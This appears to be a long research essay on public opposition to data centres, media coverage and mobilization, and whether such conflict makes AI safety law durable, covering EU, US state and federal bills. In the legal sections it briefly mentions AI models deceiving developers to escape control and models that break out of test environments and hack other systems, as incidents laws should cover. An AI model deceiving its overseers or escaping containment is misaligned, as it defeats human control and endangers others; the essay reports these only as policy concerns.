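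Survey researchers can also ask about risky opinions with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would object to a data centre near my home". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed an opinion. Researchers have used the method in China to measure hidden opposition to the Communist Party. A list experiment on data centres would show whether people object, but not whether they would protest if they could.

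Missing data accounts for much of South Korea's apparent lack of conflict, and it is the easiest explanation to test. The Sunday rallies in Doksan-dong are the kind of small, locally reported protest that international databases miss. Cantoni and colleagues note that scholars have also neglected small and unsuccessful protests, which are the majority.

People in China have fought facilities that frightened them, so remote sites and state-controlled prices probably explain much of the lack of conflict there. Repression probably explains why any remaining complaints stay separate. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, protest is so risky that silence is almost no evidence of opinion, and a comparison of countries should record public opposition there as unknown, not zero.

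## How does media coverage affect mobilization?

News coverage can help residents organise against a data centre by alerting them while a council can still refuse the project. The amount of coverage and its framing may also affect how many people object. These effects are easy to confuse because a disputed project tends to get early, heavy and critical coverage together.

### Learning of a project in time

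The most direct evidence comes from Miklian, who studied 191 American counties whose first recorded project was dated between January 2025 and August 2026. In 95 of them, local or regional journalists had identified the project by the month of its announcement. Such coverage was more common in counties with at least three local outlets.

In 15 counties, reporters published the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or public meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and residents attended or spoke in 11 of those counties. Twelve days is enough time to gather a crowd but leaves little time to study a site plan or find a lawyer.

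Early coverage went together with early protest, but not with more restrictions.

| | Counties with early coverage | Counties without early coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen action on record by the announcement month | 22 of 95 (23%) | 9 of 96 (9%) |
| First restriction in the five months after the announcement month | 11 of 82 (13%) | 10 of 82 (12%) |

The second row leaves out counties that had already adopted a restriction and those that Miklian could not follow for the full five months. The counts show no evidence of an effect on councils, but with only 82 counties in each group, they are consistent with a true difference of about ten percentage points in either direction.

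The difference in the first row is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that news caused the protest. Residents may have acted first, and reporters then covered it. Counties with several news outlets probably also have more people and more associations through which they can organise.

Miklian writes in his introduction that people in "news deserts", places with little local journalism, often learned of projects too late and were therefore less likely to resist successfully. His figures support the claim about late news but not the claim about success, and they show when stories were published rather than when people read them.

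News of disputes elsewhere could also prepare people for a project in their own county. In 43 of the 236 counties with a listed news website, an outlet had reported on a data centre dispute before the county's first project became public, typically ten months earlier. Miklian tested whether counties were more likely to adopt a restriction after another county served by the same website had done so. The estimated increase was 0.88 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to 2.67, so the data are consistent with no effect.

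*Policy responsiveness and media attention*, a Policy & Politics account of research on fracking, stresses that Americans learn about local affairs and state politics from local newspapers, not national cable television. A decision can pass quietly if local reporters aren't interested in it. When Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear power plants in 2016, reporters there thought the repeal was a non-issue. They covered it only as the passage of a bill and took their framing from the public relations staff who promoted it.

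Legally required disclosures can inform residents even where the press doesn't, as the water figure in Google's environmental statement did in Cerrillos, Chile.

### How much coverage there is

In the early 1980s Allan Mazur, an American professor of public affairs, proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of news about it, even if the news is balanced, and falls when reporters lose interest.

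Mazur notes that officials make thousands of technical decisions every year, on matters such as building standards, drug approvals and radio frequencies, and that most never cause a dispute. In his theory, a few become controversial after a government agency, a campaign group or a prominent scientist brings a hazard to well-placed journalists, who then quote experts on both sides. Readers who can't judge between the experts learn mainly that the experts disagree about a possible danger, and the cautious response is to oppose the technology. Mazur called this a "conservative public bias", meaning caution rather than right-wing politics.

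Sandman (1994), in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies*, reached similar conclusions from his work as a risk communication specialist. He held that the amount of coverage is unrelated to how serious a health risk is, that most coverage concerns blame, fear and anger, and that technical information has little or no effect on the audience. If he is right, a developer will not calm a town by sending the local paper more figures on noise and water. But Sandman's principles summarize his experience as a practitioner, which is weaker evidence than a test of them would be.

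Mazur's best-known example is nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes his view that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". According to the same article, alarming coverage of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the safety system shut the reactor down, nearly paralysed the American industry. This overstates the effect, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident. Coverage could at most have made it harder to finish or license the plants they had already ordered.

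Mazur's evidence was indirect. He compared the amount of coverage with measures such as the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters (Gutteling, 2005, *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*). Demonstrators and letter writers are a small part of the public. Demonstrations also get news coverage, so crowds and coverage would rise together even if no reader changed their mind.

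Researchers cited the hypothesis for more than twenty years without publishing new data on it. Gutteling then tested it on modern biotechnology, using an international project's data on media content and public reactions, and the results did not support it. A negative result for one technology is not conclusive, but this test was more direct than any of Mazur's.

Other research on GM crops fits the theory only loosely. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites an analysis of newspapers around the world from 1996 to 2013, which found mildly positive coverage overall. Those years include the height of European resistance to GM food, so the public evidently could turn against the crops without negative coverage worldwide. But the average could easily hide negative coverage in the countries where people objected most.

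The same article describes how a 2012 study changed coverage in Kenya. The study, by the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues, reported harm to rats fed on GM maize and was later retracted by the journal. Kenyan newspapers put significantly more emphasis on risk after it appeared. This is the kind of beginning Mazur describes, in which a single source raises the alarm.

Mazur's theory cannot explain why the same news has different effects in different countries. Chernobyl was a major story across Western Europe, but protest rose sharply only in West Germany. In the United States, the scares over monarch butterflies and StarLink maize rose and faded much as Mazur would expect, but the amount of coverage doesn't explain why no campaign kept them in the news.

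The effect of media coverage also depends on the type of danger. *Social amplification of risk* compared the physical consequences, media coverage and public perception of 128 hazard events. Social responses to the events, including coverage, substantially affected their social and economic impact, but this effect was related to the characteristics of the risks. The same number of articles is therefore unlikely to have the same effect for every technology.

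Opinion about American data centres is at least consistent with Mazur's argument about the quantity of news. Between January and August 2026, while the subject was becoming a national story, the share of Americans who told Pew that data centres were mostly bad rose on all five questions. News about bills and water alone would have given people no obvious reason to think worse of the effect on jobs and local tax income too. But opponents were also attacking the promised jobs and the tax breaks, so people may have been responding to those arguments rather than to the quantity of news.

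### A film about fracking

Research on fracking comes closest to separating the effect of the amount of coverage from the effect of its framing. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) studies the effects of *Gasland*, Josh Fox's 2010 documentary in which people living near gas wells set their tap water on fire.

American newspapers wrote more about fracking after HBO showed the documentary *Gasland*, and again after its Oscar nomination, but they did not adopt its emphasis on water. In the month of the HBO release, the word "water" fell from 2% to 1.1% of all words in newspaper articles about fracking, while on Twitter it rose from 1.2% to 1.6%. Vasi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to journalists' habit of giving both sides equal weight.

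They then followed 3,322 cities and towns in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia daily from July 2010 to May 2013. In the two months after a local screening, the rate of anti-fracking events within five miles was about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been. Over four months, the increase was about 19%. These events made a local ban more likely, but screenings had no clear effect on bans except through the events they encouraged.

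The estimate for the day of the screening was far larger, at roughly 14 times the normal rate. Activists probably listed some screenings, or the discussions after them, as events, so the figures for the following months are more reliable.

Local people and non-profit groups chose where to show the film, so screenings may have gone to towns that were about to protest anyway. Vasi and colleagues therefore compared towns that had screenings with similar towns that did not, and still found an effect in the two months after a screening. The comparison accounts for differences they could measure, such as income and population, but not for an energetic local organiser who might arrange both a screening and a rally.

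A screening also brings sympathetic people together in one room, often hundreds according to Fox, where they can exchange phone numbers and plan a meeting. The effect may come from the gathering as much as from the film. Vasi and colleagues also found that towns with more non-profit organisations held more events, while towns near recorded cases of water contamination did not. This supports the theory that protest depends on resources, and it suggests that the film would have produced fewer protests if people had watched it alone at home.

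### How newspapers present AI

A country's press might make people more willing to resist data centres by presenting AI as a danger, or less willing by presenting it as progress. Cross-national research shows that coverage differs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites a study in which 86% of German articles presented AI positively, emphasising science and economic modernisation. Chinese state-aligned media stressed national pride and optimism, and hardly mentioned risk. The review also cites a comparison of newspapers in which left-leaning ones were more likely to write about fairness and inequality, and centre-right ones about competitiveness and national leadership.

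National interest also influences what journalists leave out. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites research arguing that mainstream Canadian media were reluctant to cover AI controversies because Canada saw its AI industry as a national project. It also cites research finding that American articles on generative AI were more positive than those in other English-speaking countries, mainly because of specialised and local outlets.

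By contrast, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stories about AI have a cautionary bias compared with stories from the rest of the world. Both findings can be true, because the comparisons are with different countries and opinion about AI in the United States may have made the coverage more negative in the meantime.

Hope is a more common theme in poorer countries. Mota found that developing countries place the greatest hopes in AI as a way to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (summarised in Freie Universität Berlin, 2026). Journalists often described the rivalry between China and the United States, one of the main storylines, as a race or a matter of national security. A government that wants to build a data centre can use the same framing, as Indian leaders have done.

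This research is hard to combine into one ranking of countries because the studies differ in subject, period and method. The earlier studies listed in *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) include work on digital technology at work in eight European countries, AI news in China and the United States, British headlines about ChatGPT, and coverage of ChatGPT's launch in five Spanish newspapers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using one list of AI risks to compare coverage in richer and poorer countries. It warns regulators who use the news to judge AI's dangers to allow for national and political differences in what journalists report.

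Newspapers' framing of AI matches public opinion in some countries but not in others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that surveys across Europe link differences in framing to differences in attitudes. Germans, whose press is favourable to AI, are less worried about it than most publics that Pew surveyed. Canadians, however, were among the most nervous in Ipsos' survey, although their mainstream press supposedly avoided controversy. Public worry may also influence coverage, because editors write for their readers.

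News about AI mostly covers risks other than those of data centres. In *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars*, Ahmad, Arif and colleagues (2026) studied how news media in 19 countries covered deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video. The threats ranged from political and legal to economic, and the proposed remedies from technical tools to education. A reader could follow this coverage closely without learning anything about how data centres affect local power and water supplies.

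Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, object to news and protest that treat "AI" as a single menace. They note that protesters' posters range from killer robots to figures on chatbots' water use. They argue that this vagueness feeds a moral panic, which distracts people from real harms and helps AI companies by making their products look more powerful than they are. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure any coverage. It applies better to marches against AI in general than to a planning dispute.

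### Testing how a data centre is described

The frames available for data centres resemble those for fracking. In *Fracturing Debate?*, Matthews and Hansen (2019) reviewed research on fracking news and found that economic benefits were one of its main divisions. *The Infrastructure Divide* reports that the political scientist Julia Rone identified nine main topics of concern about data centres in the Netherlands, using 111 regional newspaper articles and interviews with politicians and activists. Lists of the arguments in circulation don't show which ones changed people's minds.

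Comparing polls is not much more informative. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites a 2025 survey by Airedale, a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres, in which 45% expected a data centre to have a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. Pew's respondents were far more negative a year later. The two surveys differed in wording, sponsor, sample and date, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

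A framing experiment gives randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same project. One group might read that it would raise electricity bills, another that it would use scarce water, a third that it would bring construction jobs, and a fourth that it would keep the country ahead of China. A fifth would read only its size and location. Because the groups are random, any difference in their responses beyond chance comes from the description.

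The groups need to be large, because with 500 people in each and about 40% support, gaps of up to six percentage points would often arise by chance.

Even a large effect in a survey experiment might not last. People who read a paragraph about bills may forget it within a week, and in a real dispute they would also hear the developer's reply. Ticking "oppose" is easy, so an experiment meant to explain mobilization should also ask participants to do something that takes effort, such as signing a petition to the council.

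### What Reddit users respond to

*The Infrastructure Divide* analysed 798 Reddit posts about data centres and 102,328 comments on them, most of them from 2025 and January 2026. A language model classified 246 posts as hostile, 96 as favourable and 456 as neither. Hostile posts drew about 8.5 times as many comments as favourable ones in total, and about 3.3 times as many per post.

The model sorted posts using rules that two engineers had written. Under one rule, a post that reported the rejection of a data centre counted as hostile, even if the user had only shared a link. The count of 246 hostile posts therefore reflects both users' opinions and how often opponents made the news. The favourable posts are also unreliable, since only 12 of the 96 were clear and relevant enough for the researchers to sort by theme.

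Most hostile posts were about practical matters. About 43% were about water and electricity, and 34% were about disputed approvals and secrecy. Another 13% were political, including calls for a pause, and 8% were about who would bear the costs and who would benefit.

In the posts that drew the most votes and comments, the five leading phrases came from only three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause, a Wyoming data centre expected to use five times as much power as the state's residents, and doubts from IBM's chief executive that the spending would pay off. Commenters mostly discussed power plants and cooling.

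National news therefore seems to have drawn people into the discussion, where they raised the same practical complaints that residents bring to hearings. But the researchers did not vary what users saw, so they could not tell whether the news changed anyone's opinion. Posts hostile to data centres received about the same proportion of positive votes as favourable ones, which suggests that users were paying attention to the subject more than punishing anyone who defended data centres.

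### Protest also makes news

Media coverage may be as much a result of protest as a cause of it. A hall full of angry residents makes a better news story than a council quietly considering a rezoning. Organisers know this, and a national day of action, such as the American one in July 2026, gives reporters one large event to cover instead of many small ones.

Protest can change the tone of the coverage as well as its amount. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* studied German news about the moderate climate movement Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. As coverage of either movement's protests accumulated, right-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future and left-leaning outlets became less favourable. If data centre protests work the same way, a campaign can't count on winning over the whole press by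 staying in the news.

To establish the order of events, researchers would need the exact dates of the first article and the first petition in each county, and interviews with campaigners about how they first heard of the project. Even then, an announcement by the developer might have caused both the article and the petition.

A better approach is to find changes in coverage that have nothing to do with the project. If a developer's plan becomes public in the week of a hurricane or a national election, reporters will probably give it less space. If residents of towns where this happens organise less or later than residents elsewhere, the reduced coverage is likely part of the cause. Newspaper closures offer another test, although a town that loses its paper is often losing people and businesses too, which could weaken protest by itself.

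Comparisons within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, because governments that restrict the press usually restrict protest as well. In Japan or India, researchers could compare proposed sites of similar size that the local-language press covered early with those it covered late, and count the petitions and court cases that followed.

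## Does public conflict make AI safety law more durable?

Some people who oppose data centres also want governments to control the AI models that run inside them. AI safety regulation is law meant to reduce severe risks from advanced models, for example by making developers test them, report dangerous incidents or get approval before a release. Governments passed the first such laws in 2024 and 2025, and companies and their allies have delayed, softened or tried to override several. A durable law survives changes of government and pressure from opponents, and still has its intended effect. Anger about data centres might make safety law more durable by keeping politicians' attention on AI, or less durable by tying it to a dispute that ends when electricity bills come down.

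### Who each kind of law protects

Limits on data centres protect people who live near a site or share its power grid. Councils, utilities and planning boards enforce them, and neighbours can hear whether a noise limit works. AI safety law covers what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, wherever its computers are. Enforcing it requires a state or national agency with technical staff and access to the developer's own tests.

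The people who benefit from safety law are also harder to organise. The law gives nearly everyone a little protection against events that may never happen, and when it works, people don't see the harm it prevented. The costs fall on a few rich companies that will follow its details closely. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that laws with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated costs usually need a determined champion, often helped by a scandal, to pass.

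Residents cannot easily raise AI safety complaints through the channels they use to oppose a data centre. California's safety law, for example, bars cities and counties from making new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so a council that can refuse a data centre cannot require its owner to test models for that risk.

### Why some reforms last

Eric Patashnik, another American political scientist, studied what happened to major reforms after they were enacted in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He found that a reform remains vulnerable after it passes, because the groups that lost stay organised while the public and reporters move on. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and closed many loopholes, but no group had a strong reason to defend the simpler code, and lobbyists gradually persuaded Congress to open new loopholes. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted much better.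 Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around open competition, so the successful ones would have lost money if regulation had returned.

Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to last if it creates groups that gain from it, if firms make investments that depend on it, or if it removes the institution through which opponents could undo it, and that these conditions matter more than how popular the reform is when it passes.

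Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. When voters paid little attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they had expertise that legislators and journalists lacked and could settle details in informal working groups. Business had less control over issues that voters cared about, such as executive pay.

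AI safety law has many details of the kind Culpepper describes, such as the definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what a developer must report. A federal draft of June 2026 left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, although state laws covered them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill that followed in July included them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), but hardly any voters would have noticed the omission or the correction.

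### Two opposed predictions

These theories can support opposite predictions about data centres. One is that conflict over data centres makes safety law last longer, because protest keeps AI in the news, legislators expect voters to punish them for siding with AI companies, and the press covers repeals that might otherwise have passed unnoticed. If so, attempts to weaken safety law should fail most often when and where people are fighting over data centres.

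Another view is that public conflict makes AI safety law more fragile. If one party takes up the protest, the other may come to see safety law as part of its rival's cause and repeal it after winning an election. The protests may also end once local complaints are settled. A company can settle many of these by paying for power lines, recycling its cooling water or moving a building away from homes, none of which makes a model safer. Safety law would then lose the protesters' support while the companies kept lobbying. If this view is right, support for safety law should split by party and fall in places where developers have dealt with bills and noise. Nobody can test the second prediction properly yet, because few large disputes have ended that way.

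### What happened to Europe's law

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, soon after ChatGPT drew wide public interest to AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the EU scrambled to extend the draft to generative models, and that international meetings on AI have since shifted their focus from safety towards investment and adoption.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models and for uses. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Organisations that supply or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or policing, have "high-risk" duties, which were due to start in August 2026. European companies and several governments argued that firms were not ready, partly because the technical standards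 were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys.

Patashnik's theory explains well why the EU delayed only the high-risk duties. Those duties had not started, so nobody had yet benefited from them and many firms had spent little on compliance. The model duties already applied. Although Meta refused, most leading developers had signed a code of practice in 2025 that set out how to comply, and they had built their procedures around it, so a delay would have saved them less.

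If public attention fell further, the Commission's AI Office would defend the model rules, as would safety researchers and developers that had already paid to comply and did not want rivals to avoid the same expense. Repeal would also be difficult because it needs a Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of enough member governments. The same requirements helped the EU's rules on GM crops last. But the postponement went through this procedure in under a year, so the procedure protects a law from its opponents only while the EU's institutions want to keep that law.

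Data centre protests played no visible part in the delay, and Europe's coordinated protests against large sites began only afterwards. A bigger and earlier movement might have made the delay more embarrassing, but only if its members had a reason to care about rules on hiring software.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

The first big fight over AI safety law in the United States concerned California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes and let the state sue them. The bill divided AI companies, researchers and Democrats. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that controversy.

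Newsom signed one of them, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise alarms. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but the final version cut the maximum to $3 million. Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

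The controversy therefore led to weaker laws that may be easier to keep. Most leading developers already published safety frameworks, so the laws required them to change little. The three states also have similar requirements, so a developer that must comply in New York gains little from a repeal in California. If attention fell, the laws would still have small, permanent groups of defenders: attorneys general, the officials who receive the reports, the legislators who sponsored the bills and employees who rely on the whistleblower protections.

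A durable law must remain effective as well as stay in force. A law that requires companies to follow their own published plans could last for decades while doing little about a danger the plans ignore. How much it does depends on decisions that officials make after public attention fades. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out Senate Bill 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

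Companies that want to escape state laws would do better to persuade Congress to override them all than to get them repealed one at a time. Supporters of this federal preemption have asked for steadily less since 2025.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A clause in the House budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
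| November–December 2025 | Republican language for the annual defence bill | No enforcement | Congress left it out; President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Federal override for three years | The sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, original version | Override of new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | No vote in the full House by mid-September |
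| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws stay in force | Proposals before Congress |

Quinlan (2025) describes the second attempt to preempt state AI laws in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the third, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. The account of what the July bill would have overridden comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill.

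Public conflict over data centres isn't needed to explain the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. Local restrictions on data centres multiplied over the same period, but most came after the July 2025 vote. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had objected to losing their powers over all kinds of AI, including protections for children.

The later change also has another likely cause. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that a remarkable shift in the debate began with that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had until then dismissed such risks and tried to preempt state safety laws. Bullock still judged the June draft worse than nothing because it would have overridden so many state laws, although he thought its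 safety rules were the best anyone had proposed in Congress.

The executive order of December 2025 is better evidence on conflict over data centre sites, because it treated AI laws and data centre rules differently. It told officials to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws, but exempted state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. State power over data centres was evidently too popular or too well established to attack, but this did not protect state laws on AI models.

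### A construction halt as a bargaining chip

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to join the two causes in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026) called it one of the most aggressive positions on AI in that Congress.

The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. It covers any site that trains or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a rack of servers. The second test would also cover some large supercomputers used for other research.

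Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. The laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

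AI companies now gain when Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they would lose money every month until Congress passed a safety law. They would then lobby for at least some kind of law, alongside campaigners who cannot match their lobbying budgets.

But companies' incentive to accept the safety rules would end the day those rules passed, because nothing in the bill brings the moratorium back if a later Congress repeals them. A later Congress could also vote to end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

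The site conditions would survive a loss of public attention better than the other provisions. Neighbours with a legal right to refuse a building would fight to keep that right, as would people who feared higher bills. Neither group would have the same direct stake in the pre-release review of a chatbot. The most likely compromise would therefore keep the community veto and drop the safety review, which safety campaigners care about most.

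The bill has not come close to passing either. In March, PBS News judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, she had nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). All are Democrats, although most Republican voters also oppose a data centre in their own area.

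### Three bills on the models themselves

Members of both parties have backed bills that address AI models but not data centers. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a bill that week requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators expected none of these proposals to move. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer without reaching a floor vote. Attention had made it easier to introduce a bill but had not yet led Congress to pass one.

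By early December there were three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table adds the groups that would probably have a stake in each after the public lost interest.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy |
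| Who examines the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model's release | Binding standards, and liability for harm that models do to outsiders |
| Likely defenders if attention fell | Verifiers | Verifiers, and companies that already hold approvals | Commerce Department staff, injured people and their lawyers |

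Verifiers are a good example of the supporters Patashnik had in mind. A firm that makes its living examining AI models would lobby hard against repeal. If the companies it examined paid its fees, it would also depend on them, and might defend the requirement for inspection more keenly than its quality. Requiring approval before release could win over the largest developers too, because new rivals would have less money to cover the same expense.

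The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see more, but a hostile administration could cut their budget or reassign them without repealing anything. The Act's liability rules might prove the most durable, because they need no budget and anyone harmed by a model could still go to court, whoever was president.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with how fast AI advances. It would let the government limit the growth of a developer's capabilities or of the resources that go into its models. The government could also require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

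The bill's weak point is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would begin around the start of 2029, just as the winner of the 2028 presidential election took office. The EU's high-risk duties show how easily a government can postpone rules that have not yet begun. Sweden similarly failed to keep its promise to close its reactors within thirty years.

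Leaving state laws in force should help all three. If Congress later repealed the federal law, developers would still have to comply in California, New York and Illinois, so they would gain less from repeal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have weakened that protection, but it had wider support. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. If Republicans will sponsor a safety law only in return for preemption, a law that both parties defend may also override the state laws that would protect against its repeal.

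Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not rely on anger about data centres when they released their outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), neither Jacobs nor Maloy mentioned electricity or water. Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" and called the bill a floor that states could build on. Maloy, a Utah Republican, liked that it left room for her state's own safeguards.

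AI companies have been drafting bills too. In October Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim favours strict regulation, and other safety advocates also criticised the draft. The episode fits Culpepper's theory well, because a company with expertise privately supplied ready-made text to busy legislators, and its critics could respond only after it leaked.

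The government already reviews powerful models without any of these laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's officially voluntary reviews amounted to a licensing regime by mid-2026, despite a June executive order disclaiming one. A Republican president backs this arrangement, which shows that support for safety rules need not be limited to Democrats. But it rests on executive decisions that the next president could drop without Congress's approval.

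### What the public wants from regulation

Broad support for regulation would make a party split less likely. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most agreed that AI requires regulation. Older, better educated and richer people agreed more strongly, as did those who saw AI as a high risk. Neither left–right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference.

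People will agree with almost any statement about needing rules, so the study's experiment is more informative. Respondents repeatedly chose between two invented proposals. Each put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies to regulate, and worked at either the national or international level. These features varied at random, so their effects can be separated. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a 12-point gap that was roughly four times the gap on either of the other features.

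The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Opinion about data centre sites does not follow the same pattern. Germans were evenly split on tripling Europe's data centre capacity, and Indian farmers have fought hard for their land even though India's preference for safety was modest. Lundgren and Tallberg did their fieldwork in December 2025, before most American restrictions on data centres, so the preference for safety predates the conflict of 2026.

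The experiment covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not the tests or release permits in the federal bills. It also could not show whether the issue would influence anyone's vote. Well-off professionals and managers cared less than other people about putting safety ahead of innovation. This matters for Culpepper's argument because they resemble the people who still attend a consultation after the public has stopped following it.

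American opinion leans the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far, with the rest unsure. The first group was larger in all 50 states, including heavily Republican ones.

Americans have much less faith in the government that would write the rules and the businesses that would have to follow them. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust fell further among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group.

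Low trust could make AI safety law more or less durable. People who distrust companies are unlikely to welcome a repeal that the companies asked for. But people who distrust the government may not defend a regulator when a politician calls it useless, and they may prefer powers they can use themselves, such as a local vote on a building. In other countries, trust also depends on who the regulator is. Across 25 countries in a Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

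### Are site fights a distraction?

Some people who want strict AI safety law prefer to stay out of disputes over data centres. A developer can still train a dangerous model in a data centre with quiet fans and its own power station. Campaigners who spend a year on a noise ordinance also have less time and money to work on the legal definition of a safety incident. TrueDot's survey found that, when it comes to data centres, voters worry more about their bills than about harms from AI.

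A halt in one country may also just move data centers abroad. Singapore's pause sent developers to Johor, and a national American moratorium could send them to the Gulf. To prevent this, the moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would affect many countries, since American companies design most advanced chips, but it would not stop China from building data centers with its own chips.

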